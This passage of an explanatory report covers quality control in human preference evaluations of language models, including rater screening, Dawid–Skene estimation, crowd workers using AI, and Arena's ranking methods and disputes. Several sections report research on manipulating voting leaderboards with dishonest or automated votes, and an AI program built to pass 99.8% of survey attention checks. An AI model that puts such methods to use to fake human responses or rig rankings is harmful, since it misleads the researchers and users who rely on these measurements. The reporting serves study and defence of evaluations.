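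**Unanimous pairs** are ordinary pairs from the study on which several experts all agreed, so they look exactly like the other items. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should apply a user's stored preferences, kept only the labels on which all three annotators agreed. This excluded cases such as an unusual format that some people find easier to read and others find unsuitable in a formal message. Gold questions made from unanimous pairs therefore can't test how raters handle points on which reasonable people differ. Three experts are also too few to establish a right answer. If experts are evenly divided on a pair, three of them will agree by chance 25% of the time, and five will agree 6% of the time.

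Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, find candidate gold questions automatically using a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They keep the pairs on which its prediction is most certain. In most of their six datasets, the most certain tenth of predictions matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time. Some selected pairs may still be mislabelled, so they suggest that experts check the list. A reward model that favours long answers would also tend to select pairs where the longer answer won, and these gold questions would reward raters for the same bias.

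All of these methods produce easy pairs, so a rater can pass by noticing only large differences. A rater who guesses whenever two answers are close could get every gold question right and still contribute almost nothing on the close pairs, which need the most judgements. Harder gold questions don't solve the problem, because careful raters would often fail them too. On pairs that divide careful people 60 to 40, a careful rater would match the majority on eight or more out of ten only 17% of the time.

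The correct answers to gold questions also need to vary. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) put ten pre-judged items in each set of 50 and required raters to mark more than 95% of them inappropriate, so a rater who marked everything inappropriate would have passed. In a pairwise study, the better answer should be on the left in half the gold questions and be the longer one in half.

### Do ordinary-looking questions work better?

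Liu and colleagues argue that gold questions should look like the other items, because raters who recognise a test may concentrate only on the test. They tried this with 90 workers on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each worker chose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were checks. For half the workers, the checks were ordinary-looking gold questions, while the other half saw the same two questions with an added instruction naming the answer to select.

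Workers who passed the ordinary-looking questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven comparisons, and those who failed at least one were right on 81.1%. With the instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was wider with the ordinary-looking questions (11 points instead of 7), as Liu and colleagues predicted. But with 45 workers per version and seven comparisons each, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

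The workers who failed still gave useful judgements. In one of the models that Liu and colleagues propose, a rater judges properly a fraction θ of the time and guesses otherwise. On questions with a clear answer, this rater is right with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2. The 81.1% accuracy of the workers who failed corresponds to θ = 0.62, and the 92.2% accuracy of those who passed corresponds to θ = 0.84. The information in a judgement grows with θ², so a judgement from someone who failed carries a little over half as much information as one from someone who passed. An evaluator who can estimate θ for each rater will therefore learn more by giving weaker raters less weight than by discarding their judgements.

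Raters who know they will earn a bonus for passing can reduce their effort until they only just qualify, which keeps many of them near the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. By that formula, going from 10 questions to 40 divides the variance by about 2.5. If raters put in the same effort whatever the rules, the variance would fall exponentially. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, far more than most raters in a pairwise study would see.

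### Setting the pass mark

Suppose each rater answers ten gold questions with two options each. The table compares a rater who guesses every time, a half-attentive rater who is right 70% of the time, and a careful rater who is right 90% of the time. The last column assumes the evaluator hires 80 careful raters and 20 who guess, and shows how many careful raters would provide the same statistical power as those who remain after screening.

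| Pass mark | Guesser passes | Half-attentive rater passes | Careful rater passes | Equivalent careful raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64 |
| 6 | 38% | 85% | 99.8% | 73 |
| 7 | 17% | 65% | 98.7% | 76 |
| 8 | 5.5% | 38% | 93% | 73 |
| 9 | 1.1% | 15% | 74% | 59 |

A pass mark of eight removes nearly all the guessers but also excludes about six of the 80 careful raters, so a mark of seven leaves slightly more useful work. A mark of nine is worse than no screening. The best mark depends on how many raters guess, which the evaluator can estimate from a pilot.

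Using more gold questions separates guessers from careful raters better. With twenty questions and a pass mark of 15, about 2% of guessers and 99% of careful raters pass. But if a tenth of the pairs are gold questions, a rater has to judge 200 pairs to see twenty of them. Someone who judges 15 pairs, the efficient number in the earlier example about training costs, would see only one or two.

### A current protocol

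*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its quality control in more detail than most papers. The study used human judgements to test a method for choosing among a model's candidate answers. Five people judged each item, either by scoring it or by comparing two answers.

1. Raters complete a short training module. They then score a shared set of examples and receive feedback.
2. About 10% of the items in the main study are checks, in random positions. Some are attention checks, which either name the answer to give or include an obviously irrelevant answer. The others are gold questions that the researchers labelled themselves.
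3. The researchers exclude raters who repeatedly fail attention checks, "e.g., > 2 failures", or who miss more than about 20% of the gold questions.
4. They discard the excluded raters' affected work and give it to other people.
5. They also filter out extremely short completion times and nearly constant scores.

Zou and colleagues offer the two thresholds as examples and don't justify them. Whether they are sensible depends on how many items each person judges, and for 100 items they are reasonable. A rater would then see about five attention checks and five gold questions, and would be excluded for missing two gold questions. This would exclude 8% of raters who are right 90% of the time. If every check has two options, a guesser would pass the gold questions 19% of the time and the attention checks half the time, so about 9% of guessers would pass both.

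The rule about attention checks becomes too strict in longer jobs because it limits the number of failures, not the failure rate. A careful rater who fails 5% of attention checks has about a 0.1% chance of more than two failures after 100 items, but a 46% chance after 1,000. *ConVAWG* also sets its limit at two failures. A percentage limit would be fairer, and an evaluator can choose one by calculating how many careful raters and how many guessers each possible limit would exclude. Few papers give readers enough information to check this choice, since only 6% of those in the audit described earlier reported any filtering of the data.

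In *DARC*, Zou and colleagues deliberately recruited people with different preferences because they treat disagreement as information. But they also decided which answers to the gold questions were right. If any of those questions depend on taste, the screening will remove some of the people the study set out to include.

### Qualification tests and training

A qualification test puts the checks before the main work, so that the evaluator doesn't pay for 15 judgements before discovering that a rater is guessing. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used about ten attention checks per 100 items in its qualification test, five in a pilot and three in the main round. Candidates needed 80% to pass, and one failed with two out of three. The researchers also excluded the candidate with the low kappa, and the remaining six all scored 100% on the checks in the main round.

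With only three checks, a pass mark of 80% allows no mistakes, so a careful rater who slips on 5% of checks would fail 14% of the time. A longer test is fairer but costs more. Ten gold questions at five minutes each take 50 minutes. If the rater then makes 15 judgements at the same speed, that work takes 75 minutes, and the test adds two-thirds to its cost. Long tests make sense only for raters who will stay for a while. The evaluator should also keep a few checks in the main study, because people may try harder during a test than afterwards.

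Training rounds keep careful raters from misunderstanding the task. A rater judges practice pairs and sees an explanation after each. This works well for matters of fact and for the meaning of instructions, such as whether a refusal can count as the better answer. On matters of taste, it raises agreement but makes the results less accurate.

### Time limits and suspicious patterns

Some carelessness can be detected without gold questions. In *XPASS-Vis* (2026), where people rated the attractiveness of images and videos, the researchers did the task themselves to find out how fast an honest rater could be. They set minimum times of 10 seconds for an image and 30 for a video clip. They deleted 3,254 responses that were faster than this, and excluded anyone who was too fast more than 20% of the time. They also excluded people who gave nearly the same rating throughout or whose ratings changed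 a great deal when an item was repeated. In total, they excluded 16 of 145 raters.

A pairwise study of text can base its minimum time per verdict on the length of the answers. Two answers of 300 words take over a minute to read, even at a fast 500 words a minute. A ten-second verdict may still be honest if one answer is blank or in the wrong language, so a rater's share of fast verdicts is better evidence of carelessness than any single one. Always clicking the same side is another clear sign. If the study randomises the order and a rater has no position bias, the chance of their choosing the left answer 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

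*XPASS-Vis* flagged raters whose inconsistency or repetition was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group average. A rule like this can fail when many raters are careless. Suppose 80% of raters have an inconsistency score of 1 and the other 20% have a score of 3. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the limit is 3.4 and nobody is flagged. A fixed limit based on raters known to be careful would avoid this.

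*PhyGround* (2026), in which people scored how well AI-generated videos obeyed the laws of physics, removed raters only if they showed several signs of carelessness together. Disagreement with other raters was one sign but never enough alone, because honest raters can be stricter or more lenient than others. The procedure still removed 107 of 459 raters (23%), while *XPASS-Vis* removed 11%. Without knowing which raters were really careless, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the raters or the rules.

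### Estimating reliability without gold questions

If several people judge each pair, their disagreements can also be used to estimate how reliable each rater is. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979. Their model assumes that every pair has a true but unobserved verdict. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they answer A, B or tie for each possible true verdict. The model also assumes that, given the true verdict, raters make errors independently.

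*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combines two language models' labels for comments in computer code, sets out the calculation. For pairwise judgements, it goes like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each pair as a provisional truth.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with the provisional truth and fill in their confusion matrix. Also calculate how common each true verdict is.
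3. Go back to each pair. For every possible truth, multiply how common it is by the probability that each rater would have given the verdict they gave. Scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Use these probabilities as the new provisional truth and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

As an example of step 3, suppose A and B are correct equally often and there are no ties. Rater 1 is right 90% of the time and says A. Raters 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time and say B. The product for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of A is therefore 0.144/0.180, or 80%, even though two of the three raters said B.

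Disagreements between raters can reveal which of them are right more often, as a simplified case shows. Suppose three raters choose between two verdicts, and each rater's accuracy is the same whichever verdict is correct. For a rater with accuracy p, let r = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect rater. If two raters agree on a share g of pairs, then 2g − 1 equals the product of their r values. Say raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%, so the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives r² = 0.64 for rater 1, so r is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

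Two raters give one agreement rate but two unknown accuracies, so agreement alone can't show which rater is better. The GitHub study had only two language models as raters, but it started the calculation from 400 human labels. The statistical model also fits the data equally well if every label is reversed and good raters become bad ones. Ruling that out takes information from outside the data, such as human labels.

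### Where the Dawid–Skene model fails

**Shared bias.** Suppose raters 2 and 3 always choose the longer answer, so they agree on every pair, while rater 1 reads carefully and agrees with them 60% of the time. The calculation above gives raters 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100% and rater 1 an accuracy of 60%, because it assumes that raters' errors are independent and so counts shared bias as accuracy. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on combining model judges, describes newer methods that allow for bias and correlation between judges.

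**Few judgements per rater.** With three answer options, a rater's confusion matrix has six numbers to estimate, so 15 judgements provide only two or three per number. Even if the true verdicts were known, 15 judgements would measure an accuracy of 80% only to within about 20 percentage points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid–Skene with a simpler model called GLAD, which gives each rater one ability score and each item one difficulty score. GLAD has fewer numbers to estimate per rater, but it can't represent a rater who makes one kind of mistake more than another.

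The lack of a true verdict is the most serious problem for preferences, because the Dawid–Skene model treats a minority taste as error, as in the *NUTMEG* simulations described earlier. *AGORA* (2026) examines a related mismatch for model judges that score answers. It proves that when the Dawid–Skene model sorts quality that varies by degree into a few classes, part of the resulting loss remains however many items there are.

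*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) applied Dawid–Skene to human judgements of which of two texts expressed more fear of immigration. The Dawid–Skene verdicts had only "moderately strong agreement" with the majority verdicts, so the choice of method changed some of the labels. That question plausibly has a right answer for most pairs. For questions of taste, Dawid–Skene is more useful for identifying raters to investigate than for correcting their votes.

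### Raters who use language models

A rater may also let a language model do the work. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025, first released in 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that the rate of language-model use on a text summarisation task was around 30% when the instructions didn't mention it. Asking workers not to use a model, and making it harder to copy text, reduced the rate by about half.

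Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI program that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, so passing one is no longer good evidence that a person is answering. The experiment didn't measure how many such programs take part in real studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the danger and confused separate risks. One contributor to the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

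In April 2026, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported on a study of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 providers. A detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of them as likely to contain text not written by a human. It also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, but the flagged responses were of such low quality that the study's lead author thought they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Prolific built the tool and paid for the study, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the tool.

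An independent team, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), found more suspicious responses in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to people in person and to respondents from seven platforms. Their tests for AI flagged 2.4% of the in-person respondents, 6% of those from Prolific and 41% of those from Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure wasn't significantly different from the in-person one. Each platform's sample had only 76 to 205 respondents, so the percentages are rough. Some of those flagged may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

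The most direct evidence of people asking a chatbot for help comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues' *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They matched 408 Prolific workers' donated ChatGPT histories with those workers' submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and the rate hadn't detectably risen in more than three years. Yet 68% of the workers had used it at least once. Published estimates differ so much partly because some count people and others count pieces of work. They also vary with the type of task, and many of the higher estimates come from tasks that involve writing.

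The 1% figure could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. A small group, 5% of the workers, made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, but the published figures imply that even they had help on only about 6% of their submissions.

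None of these studies measured pairwise judgements of language models. Clicking A or B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters have less reason to ask for help, but reading two long answers is tedious. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so the practice isn't confined to writing.

### What AI assistance does to a comparison

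If 1% of verdicts were AI-assisted and those verdicts were random, the comparison would need 2% more judgements. Sehgal and colleagues mention a simulation in which AI help on 10% of submissions reduced an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, the same loss that 10% of random answers would cause. But a language model's verdicts aren't random, and if it prefers longer answers, the raters who rely on it will push the win rate towards the wordier model.

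The damage is greater when the human verdicts are used to validate a model judge. Suppose people agree with the judge on 66% of pairs, but a share s of the supposedly human verdicts comes from the same model. The measured agreement is then 0.66(1 − s) + s. If s is 1%, this gives 66.3%, which makes no practical difference. If s is 30%, the rate Veselovsky and colleagues found for summaries, it gives 76%, which would make the judge look much better than it is.

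### What platforms and researchers do now

Prolific released a check for AI-written text in May 2025 and later added one for AI programs that complete whole surveys. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the text check covers only open-ended questions, so it wouldn't examine a click on A or B. Zhang and colleagues report that the platforms with few suspicious responses have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from running many AI programs at once. Mechanical Turk, which supplied raters for many older studies, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

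Researchers have been improvising ways to detect and handle AI use by crowd workers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. They detected it mainly from writing style and unusually fast work, and only five used automated detectors. Among those 44, 57% had excluded the responses and 30% had taken no action against the workers. Pairwise judgements contain no writing to check for style, but an evaluator can ask raters for a sentence of explanation on a few pairs.

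Workers currently risk little by using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, about the same share as for unassisted ones. Even where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI, researchers paid for all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. An evaluator should still tell workers not to use AI, since asking seems to have reduced its use in the summarising task. When there must be no doubt that the verdicts are human, the evaluator can recruit a small group to judge under supervision.

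Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms vet workers by combining warning signs from many studies. The workers in their sample averaged about 1,700 submissions each, while a single evaluator may see 15 judgements and one or two checks from each rater.

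## Quality control in open public voting

Visitors in open voting are unpaid and vote only when they want to, so they don't have paid workers' incentive to hurry. In 2026, Arena counted more than 82 million votes, up from the 50 million it had reported at an earlier funding round, when it was called LMArena. At the $1.25 assumed earlier for a crowd worker's five-minute judgement, 82 million votes would cost over $100 million.

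In exchange, the organisers lose most of the controls described in the previous section. They can't choose or train the voters. Gold questions don't work either, because visitors write their own prompts and nobody knows in advance which answer is better. Usually only the person who wrote the prompt votes on the two answers, so there is no second verdict to compare. The video rankings used to be an exception, because several people on Arena's Discord server could vote on the same pair of videos, but by March 2026 only the prompt's author could vote on them.

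### Three kinds of poor vote

Zhao and colleagues divide the poor votes on open sites into three kinds:

- **Apathetic votes** come from people who click without caring which answer is better.
- **Adversarial votes** come from people who want a particular model to rise, whatever it writes.
- **Arbitrary votes** come from people who try to judge well, but on questions so open-ended that careful people disagree.

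To measure the effect of apathetic votes, one study took about 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random votes. It tracked three of the models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th place to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed in 21st.

Random votes pull win rates towards 50%, which should lift weak models and lower strong ones. But here two models that started three places apart moved in opposite directions, so chance probably explains much of the change. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the votes, so their scores were not very precise to begin with. The share of real votes that are apathetic is unknown.

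For arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students and gave them unlimited time. The students assessed models' answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, rating five qualities separately, including reasoning and writing style. Fleiss' kappa averaged about 0.06 over the 20 combinations of quality and model pair, and ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. (The published figures are a hundred times larger, presumably because they are percentages.)

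The study is small, and rating separate qualities is a different task from choosing the better answer. Still, if careful people agree this little, an organiser can't identify apathetic voters by their disagreement with others on open-ended prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, or asking voters for written reasons. Comparing rankings takes many votes per user, and the roughly 59 prompts per user in the earlier study of active Arena users were probably too few. Asking for reasons might drive some visitors away.

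They would keep arbitrary votes in the data. If people split evenly on many ordinary prompts, that is useful information about the models.

### How far biased votes move a score

Votes that always go to one model distort its score more than random votes do. Suppose a model is evenly matched with its opponents, but 1% of the votes in its comparisons always go to it. Its win rate becomes 0.99 × 50% + 1%, or 50.5%. Each point of score corresponds to 0.144 percentage points of win rate, so the model gains about 3.5 points. If that 1% of votes were random instead, its score would stay the same on average, and a model 100 points stronger than its opponents would lose about one point.

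Collecting more votes doesn't remove this 3.5-point gain if the share of biased votes stays at 1%. For a model with 27,000 votes, 1% is only 270 votes. The models ranked seventh to tenth in Arena's mid-November table were within two points of each other, so the gain could move the tenth model to seventh.

Biased voters need not be dishonest. Some may recognise the style of a model they like and vote for it out of loyalty.

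### Deliberate manipulation

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many dishonest votes it would take to change Arena's ranking if the site had no defences. The team, which included Arena's developers, used a simulated copy of the site with 1.7 million real votes. About a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the order near the top. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took about 3,100, when that model already had nearly 48,000 votes.

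Arena chooses the models at random, so an attacker would have to start far more comparisons than they could use. In the simulation, getting those 3,100 votes took about 206,000 comparisons. This gives the organisers a chance to notice the attack, as long as they track comparisons as well as votes.

Arena already had bot protection, limits on activity and checks for unusual voters, and it was adding logins and a stronger test for bots. These measures make an attack more expensive but not impossible, since a rich attacker could hire real people. Logins may also change who votes and what they ask. Arena said in the paper that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Zhao and colleagues had shown in October 2024 that the defences were incomplete by using a program to cast 100 votes on the live site, all of them ties to limit the effect on the results.

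Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied a wider range of methods on about 100,000 published votes for 55 models. Each method could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise a model by up to 45. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 added votes. The largest gains from voting took up to 10,000 added votes, while the average model in the data had only about 3,600 votes.

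A model can also rise in the ranking through votes on other models, because its rank depends on their scores. If two rivals lose enough comparisons to other models, it passes them without receiving a vote. The choice of which models to include can change the order too, because some models do unusually well or badly against particular opponents. This choice would matter little if the Bradley–Terry model described people's preferences exactly, since honest votes against any opponent would then lead to the same scores.

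### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even if every vote is honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top model (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, 2025). They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

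In the two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, ranked second, lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because each result pulls on a score in proportion to how surprising it is. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down by 0.95 units, while a win pulls it up by only 0.05. A loss to an equal opponent pulls it down by 0.50.

Other rankings were more robust. Changing the top model took 28 of 29,845 votes in Arena's vision ranking, 61 of 24,469 in its search ranking, and 92 of 3,355 on MT-Bench. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was more robust because of its expert judges and carefully written prompts. MT-Bench also has only six models in this data, so its top two may be further apart.

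These figures describe the worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. They mean that the top two models were practically tied, which a rank spread is designed to show. But Huang, Shen and colleagues also found cases where a ranking based on intervals had a single leader until they removed a few votes. A language model judged the two upsets to be untypical of what users prefer, but that is a poor reason to delete them, because removing surprising votes would make the ranking look more certain than it is.

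### What Arena filters out

Arena has logged changes to its methods since July 2025. The main changes to how it handles votes are:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger removal of repeated prompts (about 10% of votes) and of conversations that try to reveal a model's identity (under 4%) |
| 23 July 2025 | Less weight for battles that occur often, and a faster way to calculate intervals |
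| 17 September 2025 | Removal of users with statistically unusual voting patterns |
| 18 September 2025 | A "preliminary" label for models first tested anonymously |
| 13 January 2026 | More consistent use of the filters, and removal of duplicate votes in the image and video rankings |
| 12 May 2026 | Inclusion of votes from converted one-model chats, with two bias corrections |

The filter for repeated prompts covers the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, up from 0.1% in October 2024, and keeps a limited number of votes on each. Without it, a popular test question could count thousands of times. The identity filter uses a language model to find prompts such as "What is your name?".

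If the two filters removed different votes, they would remove up to 14% in total. Keeping the 1,137 votes needed to detect a margin of 0.06 would then require collecting about 1,320. That loss would matter to an evaluator who pays for votes, but Arena can replace them cheaply. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings changed very little.

Arena hasn't published its exact test for unusual voters, but the general idea is to compare a user's votes with what most people choose. If someone votes on ten pairs where 90% of people prefer the stronger model, an ordinary voter would pick that model five times or fewer in about one case in 600, while a person clicking at random would do so 62% of the time. The test works only on pairs where most people agree, and it provides little evidence about someone who votes once or twice. A cutoff of five would also wrongly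 flag about 1,600 of every million ordinary voters who cast ten such votes.

Reweighting corrects for some models appearing more often than others. If one pair of models has 3,000 votes and another has 1,000, giving each vote for the second pair three times the weight makes the two pairs count equally. This reduces precision somewhat, because a few votes now have a large influence. An average of the two win rates from these 4,000 votes is about as precise as one from 3,000 votes split evenly. Arena accordingly reported wider intervals and more ties after the change.

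### Correcting for bias in the Bradley–Terry fit

The votes from converted chats arrived with two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model they had been talking to. Arena kept the votes and added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. One way to write the result is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(s_A − s_B + p·d + q·o)/400))

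Model A is the one on the left. d is 1 for a converted chat and 0 for an ordinary battle, and p is the advantage, in points, of being on the left. o is 1 if only A comes from the earlier model's developer, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise, and q is the advantage, in points, of sharing a developer with the earlier model. The computer estimates p and q together with the models' scores. It can separate them because the same model appears on both the left and the right, and after chats with different developers' models.

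For example, suppose p is 14, which means the left answer wins 52% of the time between equal models, and q is 30. Model A is 20 points stronger than B and appears on the left, but the earlier answers came from B's developer. A's net advantage is 20 + 14 − 30, or 4 points, so it should win 50.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% without the correction. B therefore gets slightly less credit for a win.

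Random ordering cancels position bias on average, but not the same-developer advantage, which goes more often to developers whose models people often choose for ordinary chats. If that advantage, q, is 30 points, a developer that supplied 40% of the earlier answers would gain roughly 12 points in converted chats over a developer that supplied none.

The correction may also remove some real preference, because a person who chose one company's model for a chat may like how that company's models answer. Arena aims to measure what people in general prefer, so the correction makes sense there, but someone studying loyal customers would want to keep that preference in the scores.

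Style control uses the same method to adjust for how answers look. It adds a variable for the difference between the two answers in length, amount of formatting or another feature of style. For length, the variable could be the difference in word count divided by the total word count, which is 0.2 if A writes 600 words and B writes 400. Suppose the fitted weight on this variable is 100 points per unit. If A wins 57.1% of the time, a lead of 50 points, style control attributes 20 of those points to length and reduces A's lead to 30.

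The result estimates which model people would prefer if both wrote in the same style. It assumes that longer answers win because people like length. If they win partly on substance, as may have happened with the lawyers in JudgmentBench, style control takes away points the model deserved. Using one number for length also assumes that the effect is the same on every kind of prompt.

In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. It went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model as the default for its search ranking while it studied the difference. Miroyan and colleagues (2026) found in *Search Arena* that the number of citations influenced votes even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. Correcting for length would miss that effect.

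Adjusting for style does not measure whether an answer is true. In July 2026, Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with a measure of factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow and voters may not do it.

### Private testing and unequal exposure

The best-known criticism of Arena concerns how it treats developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the best score. It counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this.

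Reporting the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. The table shows the average gain for evenly matched models, using the rough interval of ±680/√n points given earlier.

| Identical versions tested | Gain with 1,000 decisive votes each | Gain with 3,000 decisive votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
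| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a difference. This is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that published only the higher score would still benefit from luck.

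The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table.

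Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an unfair gain. If the versions really differ, choosing the best one gives users a model they prefer, and Arena considers that a good thing. But the winning version is the one that best suits Arena's voters and prompts. A company that can test 27 versions will end up with a model that suits them better than if it had tested only one, and the improvement may not carry over to other uses.

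Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others. Individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles in a day, while no model from the startup Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. A small test by Zhao and colleagues fits this pattern: two models released two days after the test supplied 20% of the answers in its 100 comparisons. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

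More battles narrow the confidence intervals and give a company more examples of what Arena's users ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, so it doesn't measure performance with Arena's voters. The experiment suggests that a model can learn to do better on Arena's kind of prompt, but the size of the gain on the site itself is unknown.

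Another dispute was mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena rejected the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the battles and put the figure at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. They estimate that open-weight models, which can be downloaded but are not fully open source, received another 29.7%. The two groups total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

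### The present rules

In its reply, Arena promised to label some scores as provisional and to be clearer about which models it had retired. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, goes further on some points:

- A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking, and typically gets more. With 1,000 decisive votes, the interval is still about ±22 points at best.
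- If people voted on a model before its release, its score stays preliminary until it has enough new votes.
- A developer can get a score published shortly before release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The release must follow within two weeks.
- Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles are between public models only.
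- Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test or withhold the score.

New votes reduce the benefit of a lucky score, but slowly if the old votes still count. If a model gained 14 points from selection over 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would halve the gain to 7. The policy doesn't specify how many new votes are needed to remove the label, although Arena originally promised 2,000.

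Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of unreleased versions, and to limit each company to a small number of private tests, such as three at a time. Arena still shares the results for unreleased versions privately, lets developers withdraw unreleased models, and sets no fixed limit on the number of versions. It has adopted their proposal for a public list of retired models.

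Arena's policy states that a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments. The April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. The current version omits this example but still allows adjustments. Arena argues that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of battles, but it can't undo selective publication or take back the prompts a company has already collected.

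### Selling evaluations to the companies being ranked

Arena launched its first paid product in September 2025, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. AI developers pay for evaluations by the number of battles. Annualised revenue had reached $30 million by early 2026, according to the podcast Latent Space.

Arena sells to companies whose models it ranks, which gives it a conflict of interest even if it treats them all equally. Large customers can afford more private tests, and strictly limiting these tests could reduce Arena's revenue. Singh and colleagues' data end in April 2025, before the paid product existed, so their study can't show whether paying affects a model's public score.

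Arena publishes a fraction of its votes and the code that calculates its scores, so outside researchers can repeat the calculation on those votes and try different treatments of ties or style. They can't check which votes Arena removed from the unpublished data, or how many private versions of a model were tested before its score was published.

### Agent Arena

Pairwise votes suit short answers better than long tasks. If an agent spends an hour writing and running code, for example, few users will want to inspect two complete results. In June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a separate ranking that uses people's behaviour during such tasks instead of votes. The text ranking still uses votes.

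Each user works with one randomly chosen model. Arena then compares the average outcome for that model with the average across all models. If 62% of tasks succeed with one model and the overall average is 55%, its effect is +7 percentage points. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because each model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. The first version averaged results from five signals:

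- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the model fixed mistakes when the user pointed them out
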